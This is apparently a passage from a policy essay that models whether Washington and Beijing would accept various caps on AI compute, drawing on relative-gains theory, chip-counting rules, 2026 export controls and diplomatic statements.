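When every state gains the safety, adding states shrinks the American loss but never turns it into a gain. This reduction still matters to a government that also values its own safety. If Grieco's formula uses the average difference in gains, it becomes *U* = 4 − 3*k*/(*n* − 1). The United States then refuses when *k* is above 1.33 with two states, 2.67 with three and 12 with ten.

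An average treats all other states as equally threatening, which no government does. Suppose outsiders gain nothing and a share *w* of Washington's concern is about China. The cap is then worth 4 − 7*w* to Washington, which refuses it if *w* is above 57 percent, however many other states there are. Washington treats China as by far its main rival in its chip controls, so *w* is probably well above 57 percent.

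### A world of fewer than two powers

AI compute is too concentrated to resemble a world of many similar states. Economists measure concentration by squaring each owner's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by that total gives the number of equal owners that would produce the same concentration. The five big American companies hold 71 percent, which contributes 0.71², or 0.504, if they are counted as one owner. The equivalent number of equal powers is therefore below two even before anyone else's share is added.

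Counting capacity by location gives a less extreme result. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites SemiAnalysis data available in early 2025 that put just over half of AI data centre capacity in the United States. On that basis, the number of equal powers could be almost four. But the United States and 18 close partners together hosted more than 75 percent of capacity, and if they act as one bloc, the number falls below two again.

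No third country comes close to either power in both chips and models. The Brussels Times places Europe in an "N-2 group" of large economies far behind both. Snidal's argument therefore does little to make a cap easier to accept today. Third states matter more because their chips could count toward one side's total and they could catch up while the two leaders are capped.

### Whose chips count?

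Under *bloc accounting*, negotiators count the compute of a country's allies and clients, or the compute its companies rent abroad, toward its quota. They could assign each data centre to a country by its location, owner or users. If an American company owned a data centre in Malaysia and rented it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, the data centre would be Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

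The working ratio of 10:1 mixes two of these rules. The American figure counts chips that American companies own anywhere in the world, including in the Gulf, while the Chinese figure counts chips inside China. Beijing could fairly ask for the same rule to apply to both countries.

Suppose that, besides the 100 American and 10 Chinese units, companies in Europe, Japan and the Gulf own 20 that Beijing wants to count as American, and Chinese firms rent 5 from companies in Southeast Asia. The 20 is invented, but the 5 equals about 750,000 H100e, which is within Zakaria's range for rented chips. Counting all of these units changes the totals from 100:10 to 120:15. The ratio of American to Chinese units falls from 10:1 to 8:1, but the difference grows from 90 to 105 units.

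The counting rule then determines how much compute a quota actually allows. The last two columns assume a narrowing cap of 100 units for the United States and 30 for China, with any uncounted compute available in addition to the cap.

| What negotiators count | Stocks today | Ratio today | Compute available under the cap | Ratio under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither partners nor rentals | 100 and 10 | 10:1 | 120 and 35 | 3.4:1 |
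| Only America's partners | 120 and 10 | 12:1 | 100 and 35 | 2.9:1 |
| Only China's rentals | 100 and 15 | 6.7:1 | 120 and 30 | 4:1 |
| Both | 120 and 15 | 8:1 | 100 and 30 | 3.3:1 |

Washington does best if only Chinese rentals count, and Beijing does best if only America's partners count. If they have to treat both kinds of compute alike, Washington should prefer to count neither, because counting both would force the American side to give up 20 units, perhaps by asking Japan to close data centres. Beijing should prefer to count both, because it would lose the use of only 5 units and the gap between the two sides would fall from 85 units to 70.

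These preferences can change under a proportional freeze. If the freeze leaves out partners and rentals, both can keep growing. Suppose each quadruples, with American partners reaching 80 units and Chinese rentals reaching 20. The totals become 180 and 30, so the American lead falls from 8:1 to 6:1 even though neither country has added chips of its own. An American government concerned with the ratio would then want to count both under the freeze. If it could stop the Chinese rentals, the totals would be 180 and 10, or 18:1, and it would be happy to leave its partners out.

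Beijing can also argue that a rented chip is worth less than one it owns. A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips in peacetime, but in a crisis the owner or the host government could cut it off. A fair count might therefore give rented chips less weight than chips in China. American chips in the Gulf carry a similar risk, since the host government could seize the data centers that house them.

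### The American rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, filed a rule that assigns compute according to who uses it. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries.

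The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in American export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, these chips would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training run, so the rule covers clusters much too small to train a leading model quickly.

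Chinese companies had rented far more than that. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they could no longer buy the best American chips but seemed free to use them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. In early 2025, CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that could power about 450,000 chips, or 3 of the units used here.

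The rule's details deal with several problems that a treaty would also face:

- The threshold applies to linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by splitting its rentals among connected sites.
- It covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company.
- It applies to chips already abroad if their use changes. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
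- It exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, which the bureau considers less of a threat to national security.

The last exemption would let TikTok use American chips to choose which videos to show, while a Chinese laboratory would need permission to train a model on the same chips. In a treaty, such an exemption would reduce a cap's burden on ordinary businesses, but only if inspectors checked how chips were used.

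The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. These must include the buyer, its ultimate parent company, the destination, and the number and speed of the chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Negotiators would need much the same information to assign chips to a bloc. But the reports go only to the American government, so Beijing would hardly accept a count based on them.

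The bureau may have trouble enforcing its rule against companies that relied on its earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had told them renting out computing capacity fell outside export law. The bureau now argues that a 2023 rule already restricted chips for data centres where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls such claims about past rentals contestable. The bureau will also consider licence applications case by case, so the rule gives Washington control over Chinese rentals without necessarily ending them.

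That control affects bargaining. If Washington refused every licence and prevented evasion, the 5 rented units in the example would disappear, and China would have less to lose by agreeing to count rentals. Beijing could also argue that, since the rule assigns rented chips to China, Washington should count its partners' chips as American.

### Partners that are also suspects

The membership of an American bloc is unclear. On 15 November 2026, the day the bureau announced its rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All of them take part in Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. The State Department's statement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), announces five proposed working groups, including one on supply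 chains and one on security. The signatories also promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The declaration does not limit compute or pool anyone's chips. The rule also imposed new licence requirements on two signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, although some approved companies in the Emirates are exempt. Chip designers based in Israel, another signatory, cannot get the "authorized" status open to designers in many allied countries, according to Holland & Knight. If Washington does not trust these countries with unrestricted access to its technology, it can reasonably argue against counting all their compute as American.

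Beijing sees the group as a bloc anyway. In VOA's paraphrase, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, told reporters that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Chinese negotiators who take this view would want the signatories' chips counted on the American side.

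China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded on 29 July 2026. The Brussels Times describes it as an intergovernmental body centred on openly available models and developing countries. A country can join to get free models and still buy its hardware from Nvidia, and Beijing may have no say over how the country uses that hardware. Membership would therefore be a poor basis for counting a country's chips towards either side's total. A better test is which government could direct or switch off the chips, but that is harder to write into a treaty.

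### The suppliers

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea own little of the world's AI compute but can affect how much everyone else has. Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. A count of existing chips would give these countries almost no weight, even though they largely determine how many chips will exist next year.

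Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 220 units on McGuire's figures, more than twice the American stock at the start. A narrowing cap that froze the American stock would remove the largest group of buyers. Suppliers would have to cut production or find customers elsewhere, so they would have good reason to oppose the cap unless compensated.

The suppliers' position also makes a neutral count difficult. American export law already covers foreign factories. Under the new rule, a factory that makes certain advanced chips needs an American licence to supply them to a designer that the United States has neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chips are going. To Beijing, this looks like American control of Taiwan's output. But the suppliers also have their own interests. Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among the first signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, although Anews' *US, 9 partners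 sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

A limit on production would probably require the suppliers to join as full parties. Taiwan is the hardest case because Beijing claims it as part of China and would object to any treaty that treated it as a state. Negotiators could instead make a separate arrangement with TSMC, but inspectors at its factories would still need permission from the government in Taipei.

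### When a third state catches up

Chips that the United States and China are barred from buying could go to other countries. Suppose a third state starts with 3 units of compute and quadruples its stock every year, while the United States stays frozen at 100 and China at 10. It passes China after about ten months and the United States after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues give a similar estimate, though without a calculation. They expect an American-Chinese halt without global enforcement to last until the next closest country caught up, "likely in a couple of years".

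Most countries could not afford to rival the United States. CSIS put the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, going from 3 units to 100 would cost about $360 billion for the chips alone. Going from 3 to 10 would cost only about $26 billion, which many governments could afford. Under a proportional freeze, third states could therefore compete with China much sooner than with the United States. If Japan or another American partner overtook China, Beijing would lose its place as the second power and the United States would gain a stronger ally.

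Under a training ceiling, an outsider needs even less compute. With 100,000 H100s, worth about $2.5 billion, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. It could also start from a freely downloadable Chinese model. Engineers barred from large projects at home might move there.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repealed, shows how tight a limit on outsiders would have to be. It would have limited most countries to about 50,000 H100e each through 2027 to keep them a generation behind the frontier. CSIS reports that the rule placed the frontier at training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A government could complete a run of that size in about two months by putting all 50,000 chips in one cluster. The quota was still low enough to anger countries with large plans. Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data centre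 country in 2026, and CSIS warned that countries in its position might build a "Third Way" to avoid depending on Washington.

Scher and colleagues think that the two powers together could get nearly every other country to join. They propose an executive council that begins with only the United States and China. They also propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that join, and imposing sanctions on those that do not. Some governments might need little persuasion. The Brussels Times reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed slower AI development in September 2026, and that eight EU countries backed a call at the United Nations to control the most advanced models. But these countries do not have leading AI industries to give up, so their support is weak evidence that a state that could profit from catching up would also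 agree.

A third state that the cap doesn't bind also reverses Snidal's argument. Suppose this state gets the same 4 units of safety as everyone else and gains another 6 by catching up. Under the narrowing cap, the United States falls 3 units behind China and 6 behind the third state, an average of 4.5. The United States then refuses the cap when *k* is above 0.89, whereas it would refuse only above 1.33 if China were the only other state. More states make a cap easier to accept only if the cap limits them too, or if they are too poor or too far behind to exploit it.

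Bloc accounting could help to limit allies' compute. If Japan's chips counted toward the American quota, each new data centre in Japan would leave less room for American ones, so Washington would have a reason to restrict its ally. China would have the same reason to restrain its clients. However, Japan would be bound by a quota that two other governments had negotiated. Some countries also do not fit into either bloc. India signed the San Francisco Declaration, but it has a long tradition of nonalignment, and neither Washington nor Beijing could promise the other to keep India's compute below a fixed level.

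## Which caps Washington and Beijing would refuse

Even if negotiators agreed on whose chips to count, they would still have to choose a cap. To compare the four caps, suppose each makes both countries safer by 4 units, and each halving of the American ratio puts China 3 units ahead in gains. If Washington expects a ratio of *R* without a cap and gets *r* with one, China's gain exceeds the American gain by

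D = 3 log₂(R/r),

and Washington refuses when *k* is above 4/*D*. For Beijing, the two ratios change places. (On this scale a fall from 10:1 to 3.3:1 costs Washington 4.8 units. The original example of a narrowing cap used 3, so the limits here are stricter.)

The training ceiling caps the largest run but not the total stock of compute. Suppose each accounts for half the value of a compute lead. The table gives the level of *k* above which each government refuses.

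| Cap | Washington, expecting 15:1 | Washington, expecting 10:1 | Washington, expecting 5:1 | Beijing, expecting 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional freeze | 2.28 | Never refuses | Never refuses | 1.33 |
| Narrowing cap (100 and 30) | 0.61 | 0.84 | 2.28 | Never refuses |
| Equal ceiling, once China reaches it | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.57 | Never refuses |
| Training ceiling | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.15 | Never refuses |

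If Beijing expects the US compute lead to stay at 10:1 or grow, it has no relative-gains reason to refuse any of the four caps. Washington objects most to the equal ceiling, however it expects that lead to change. It would find the training ceiling about as hard to accept as the narrowing cap, even though the training ceiling treats both countries identically.

An official who thinks a cap is worth only 2 units of safety refuses at half these levels of *k*.

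### Freezing or narrowing the gap

The proportional freeze is probably the safest of the three caps on stocks, because it leaves the two countries with only 110 units combined. If Beijing expects a 5:1 ratio, a schedule that gradually lowers the permitted ratio to about 7:1 would double Beijing's limit from 1.33 to 2.67. Washington's limit would also be 2.67 if it compares the schedule with today's 10:1 ratio.

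A freeze also rewards a country for declaring more chips, because its initial declaration sets its quota. Friedman lists these declarations among the things governments would still have to take on trust under Plan A's inspections.

With today as the baseline, Washington would refuse the narrowing cap if its *k* were above 0.84, so a government with a *k* of 1 would refuse. Beijing has a relative-gains reason to refuse only if it expects to do better than 3.3:1 without a cap. If it expected 2:1, it would refuse if its *k* were above about 1.8.

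Lowering China's quota from 30 units to 15 would raise Washington's limit from 0.84 to 2.28. A Chinese concession worth 1 unit would instead raise it to about 1.8. Rare earths are an obvious candidate. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Beijing has already guaranteed supplies of them in return for lower tariffs, and precision-guided missiles and drones need them. A secure supply would therefore help the American military, unlike soybean purchases, although Beijing could cut it off later.

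### Equal limits

An equal ceiling would eliminate Washington's lead in compute. At a *k* of 1, Washington would accept that ceiling only if the added safety were worth almost 10 units. The safety may well be worth less than 4 units, since the two countries could end up with 200 units between them. Raising China's limit in stages would make the first step easier to accept, but Washington could then refuse a later one.

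As long as American export controls kept China far below the ceiling, Beijing would judge the cap as a freeze. It refuses a freeze above 1.33 if it expects 5:1. Beijing would therefore ask Washington to lift the controls, and lifting them would cause the loss that Washington fears.

A training ceiling takes effect faster than an equal ceiling, though it looks milder because nobody has to give up any chips. It makes the largest runs equal on its first day, provided China has enough chips for them, whereas under an equal ceiling China must first obtain 90 more units. Measured from today, Washington should prefer the training ceiling to the narrowing cap only if less than about 48 percent of the value of its lead comes from the largest run.

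Starting from 10:1 may exaggerate the loss. Epoch AI's rough estimates for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max differ by a factor of only 4.4, and from that starting point Washington's limit would be 1.25. Washington's limit would also rise, from 0.80 to 1.54, if the ceiling were set high enough that China could manage a run only a third as large, but a higher ceiling gives less protection.

Beijing has no relative-gains reason to refuse a ceiling on training, because the United States would add to its stock of chips even without one. It might still ask for a limit on how many AI systems each country runs, since American companies could shift chips from large training runs to operating more systems.

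### Would Plan A strengthen China?

Plan A combines a common ceiling on capability with a large shift in compute. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, worries that China would nearly catch up in compute, and would catch up in algorithms because companies would have to publish theirs. If the agreement collapsed and neither country destroyed the other's chips, China would enter the race in a much stronger position than it has today. If the two countries did destroy each other's chips, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute but keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson thinks China could very plausibly end up dominant, given its industrial strength, and that this would likely lead to a single global dictator.

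Davidson's figures for 2040 imply an American lead of only 1.75:1 in active compute. Washington would lose 7.5 units relative to China compared with a 10:1 lead, so at a *k* of 1 it would accept only if it gained more than 7.5 units of safety. Davidson seems to value the safety at least that highly. He calls his objection far from decisive because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. He would like a version that stays closer to the present balance.

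*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo also discussed Davidson's feedback. The chips each country keeps in storage partly answer his criticism, but they restore the old ratio only if the governments actually destroy the data centres, and they cannot undo the publication of American algorithms.

### When only the leader slows down

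If China is behind and fears that the United States will build an AI system that gives it a decisive advantage, it might ask for limits on the United States alone. It could argue that limits on Chinese training would not yet protect anyone, because only the United States is close to building such a system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a fictional case in which China threatens war and obtains an agreement that mostly restricts the United States.

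Suppose the American stock is capped at 100 units while China's remains uncapped and grows to 50. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 2:1, and Washington refuses if *k* is above 0.57. A believable threat of conflict if it refuses would make Washington more willing to accept. If refusal brought a 20 percent chance of a conflict in which each country lost 40 units, avoiding that risk would add 8 units to each country's gain. Washington would then gain 12 units and refuse only if *k* were above 1.72. At a *k* of 1, it would accept if the chance of conflict were a little over 7 percent.

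Washington might still refuse because giving in to one threat could invite another. It would probably also want the limits to apply to China eventually. If China had to stop at 20 units, the ratio would fall only to 5:1, and Washington would accept the limits for any *k* up to 1.33, even without a threat.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

The public debate in 2026 was about slowing AI in general, so it gives only indirect evidence about which compute caps Washington and Beijing would refuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted more time for safety work without halting training or losing the American lead.

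Amodei paired this with a call for tighter controls on China. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his view that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

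The controls support the slowdown by widening the lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own, so a larger lead would give them more time. For Beijing, however, this package is worse than a proportional freeze. If the controls doubled the ratio to 20:1, Beijing would refuse above 1.33 when comparing the package with today, and above 0.67 if it had expected a ratio of 5:1.

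Beijing's public reply was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the newspaper's report, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily, another state newspaper, accused the American companies of trying to slow China's advance but also urged the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone.

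Grieco's theory predicts this hostility, but so does self-interest, since losing access to chips would hurt China even if the United States gained nothing from it. The replies are little evidence of how Beijing would respond to a cap without new export controls. China shows signs of the fear that could lead a follower to seek limits on the leader. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). But Guo called for all parties to work together and did not suggest that China wanted an American slowdown.

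Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to protect the American lead. He called the efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, KPBS reports. After Xi's visit in September, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year to a year and a half, or two years by some accounts, and said a leader does not "open it up". His estimate is closer to the 17-month lag implied by a 10:1 compute ratio than to the gap of seven or eight months between the two countries' best models.

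These remarks could reflect a high *k*, but a president who saw little danger in AI would refuse a slowdown even with a low one. NDTV points out that both Trump and Amodei want to keep China from catching up. Trump has been more willing than Amodei to sell China chips, so his *k* may even be lower than Amodei's. They seem to disagree mainly about how much safety a slowdown would bring.

Amodei's support for slowing down also has limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and again wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". He would therefore probably oppose a narrowing cap or an equal ceiling that gave China more chips.

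### What the summits produced

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists both, and China's foreign ministry confirmed them, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither measure changes the balance of compute, so the formula predicts that both governments would accept them at any *k*. The measures also require very little of either government, so they are a weak test of the theory.

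At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator and the claim needs better support. The understanding on human control of military AI did not cover chips.

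Xi's general support for keeping AI under human control does not commit him to any ratio of American to Chinese compute, so he could still refuse a freeze at today's 10:1. Trump's refusal to slow down would also rule out that freeze, even though it would preserve the American lead and, under Grieco's formula, Washington has no relative-gains reason to reject it. Trump may expect the lead to grow without a freeze, see little danger for a freeze to prevent, or want a larger lead than a defensive state needs.
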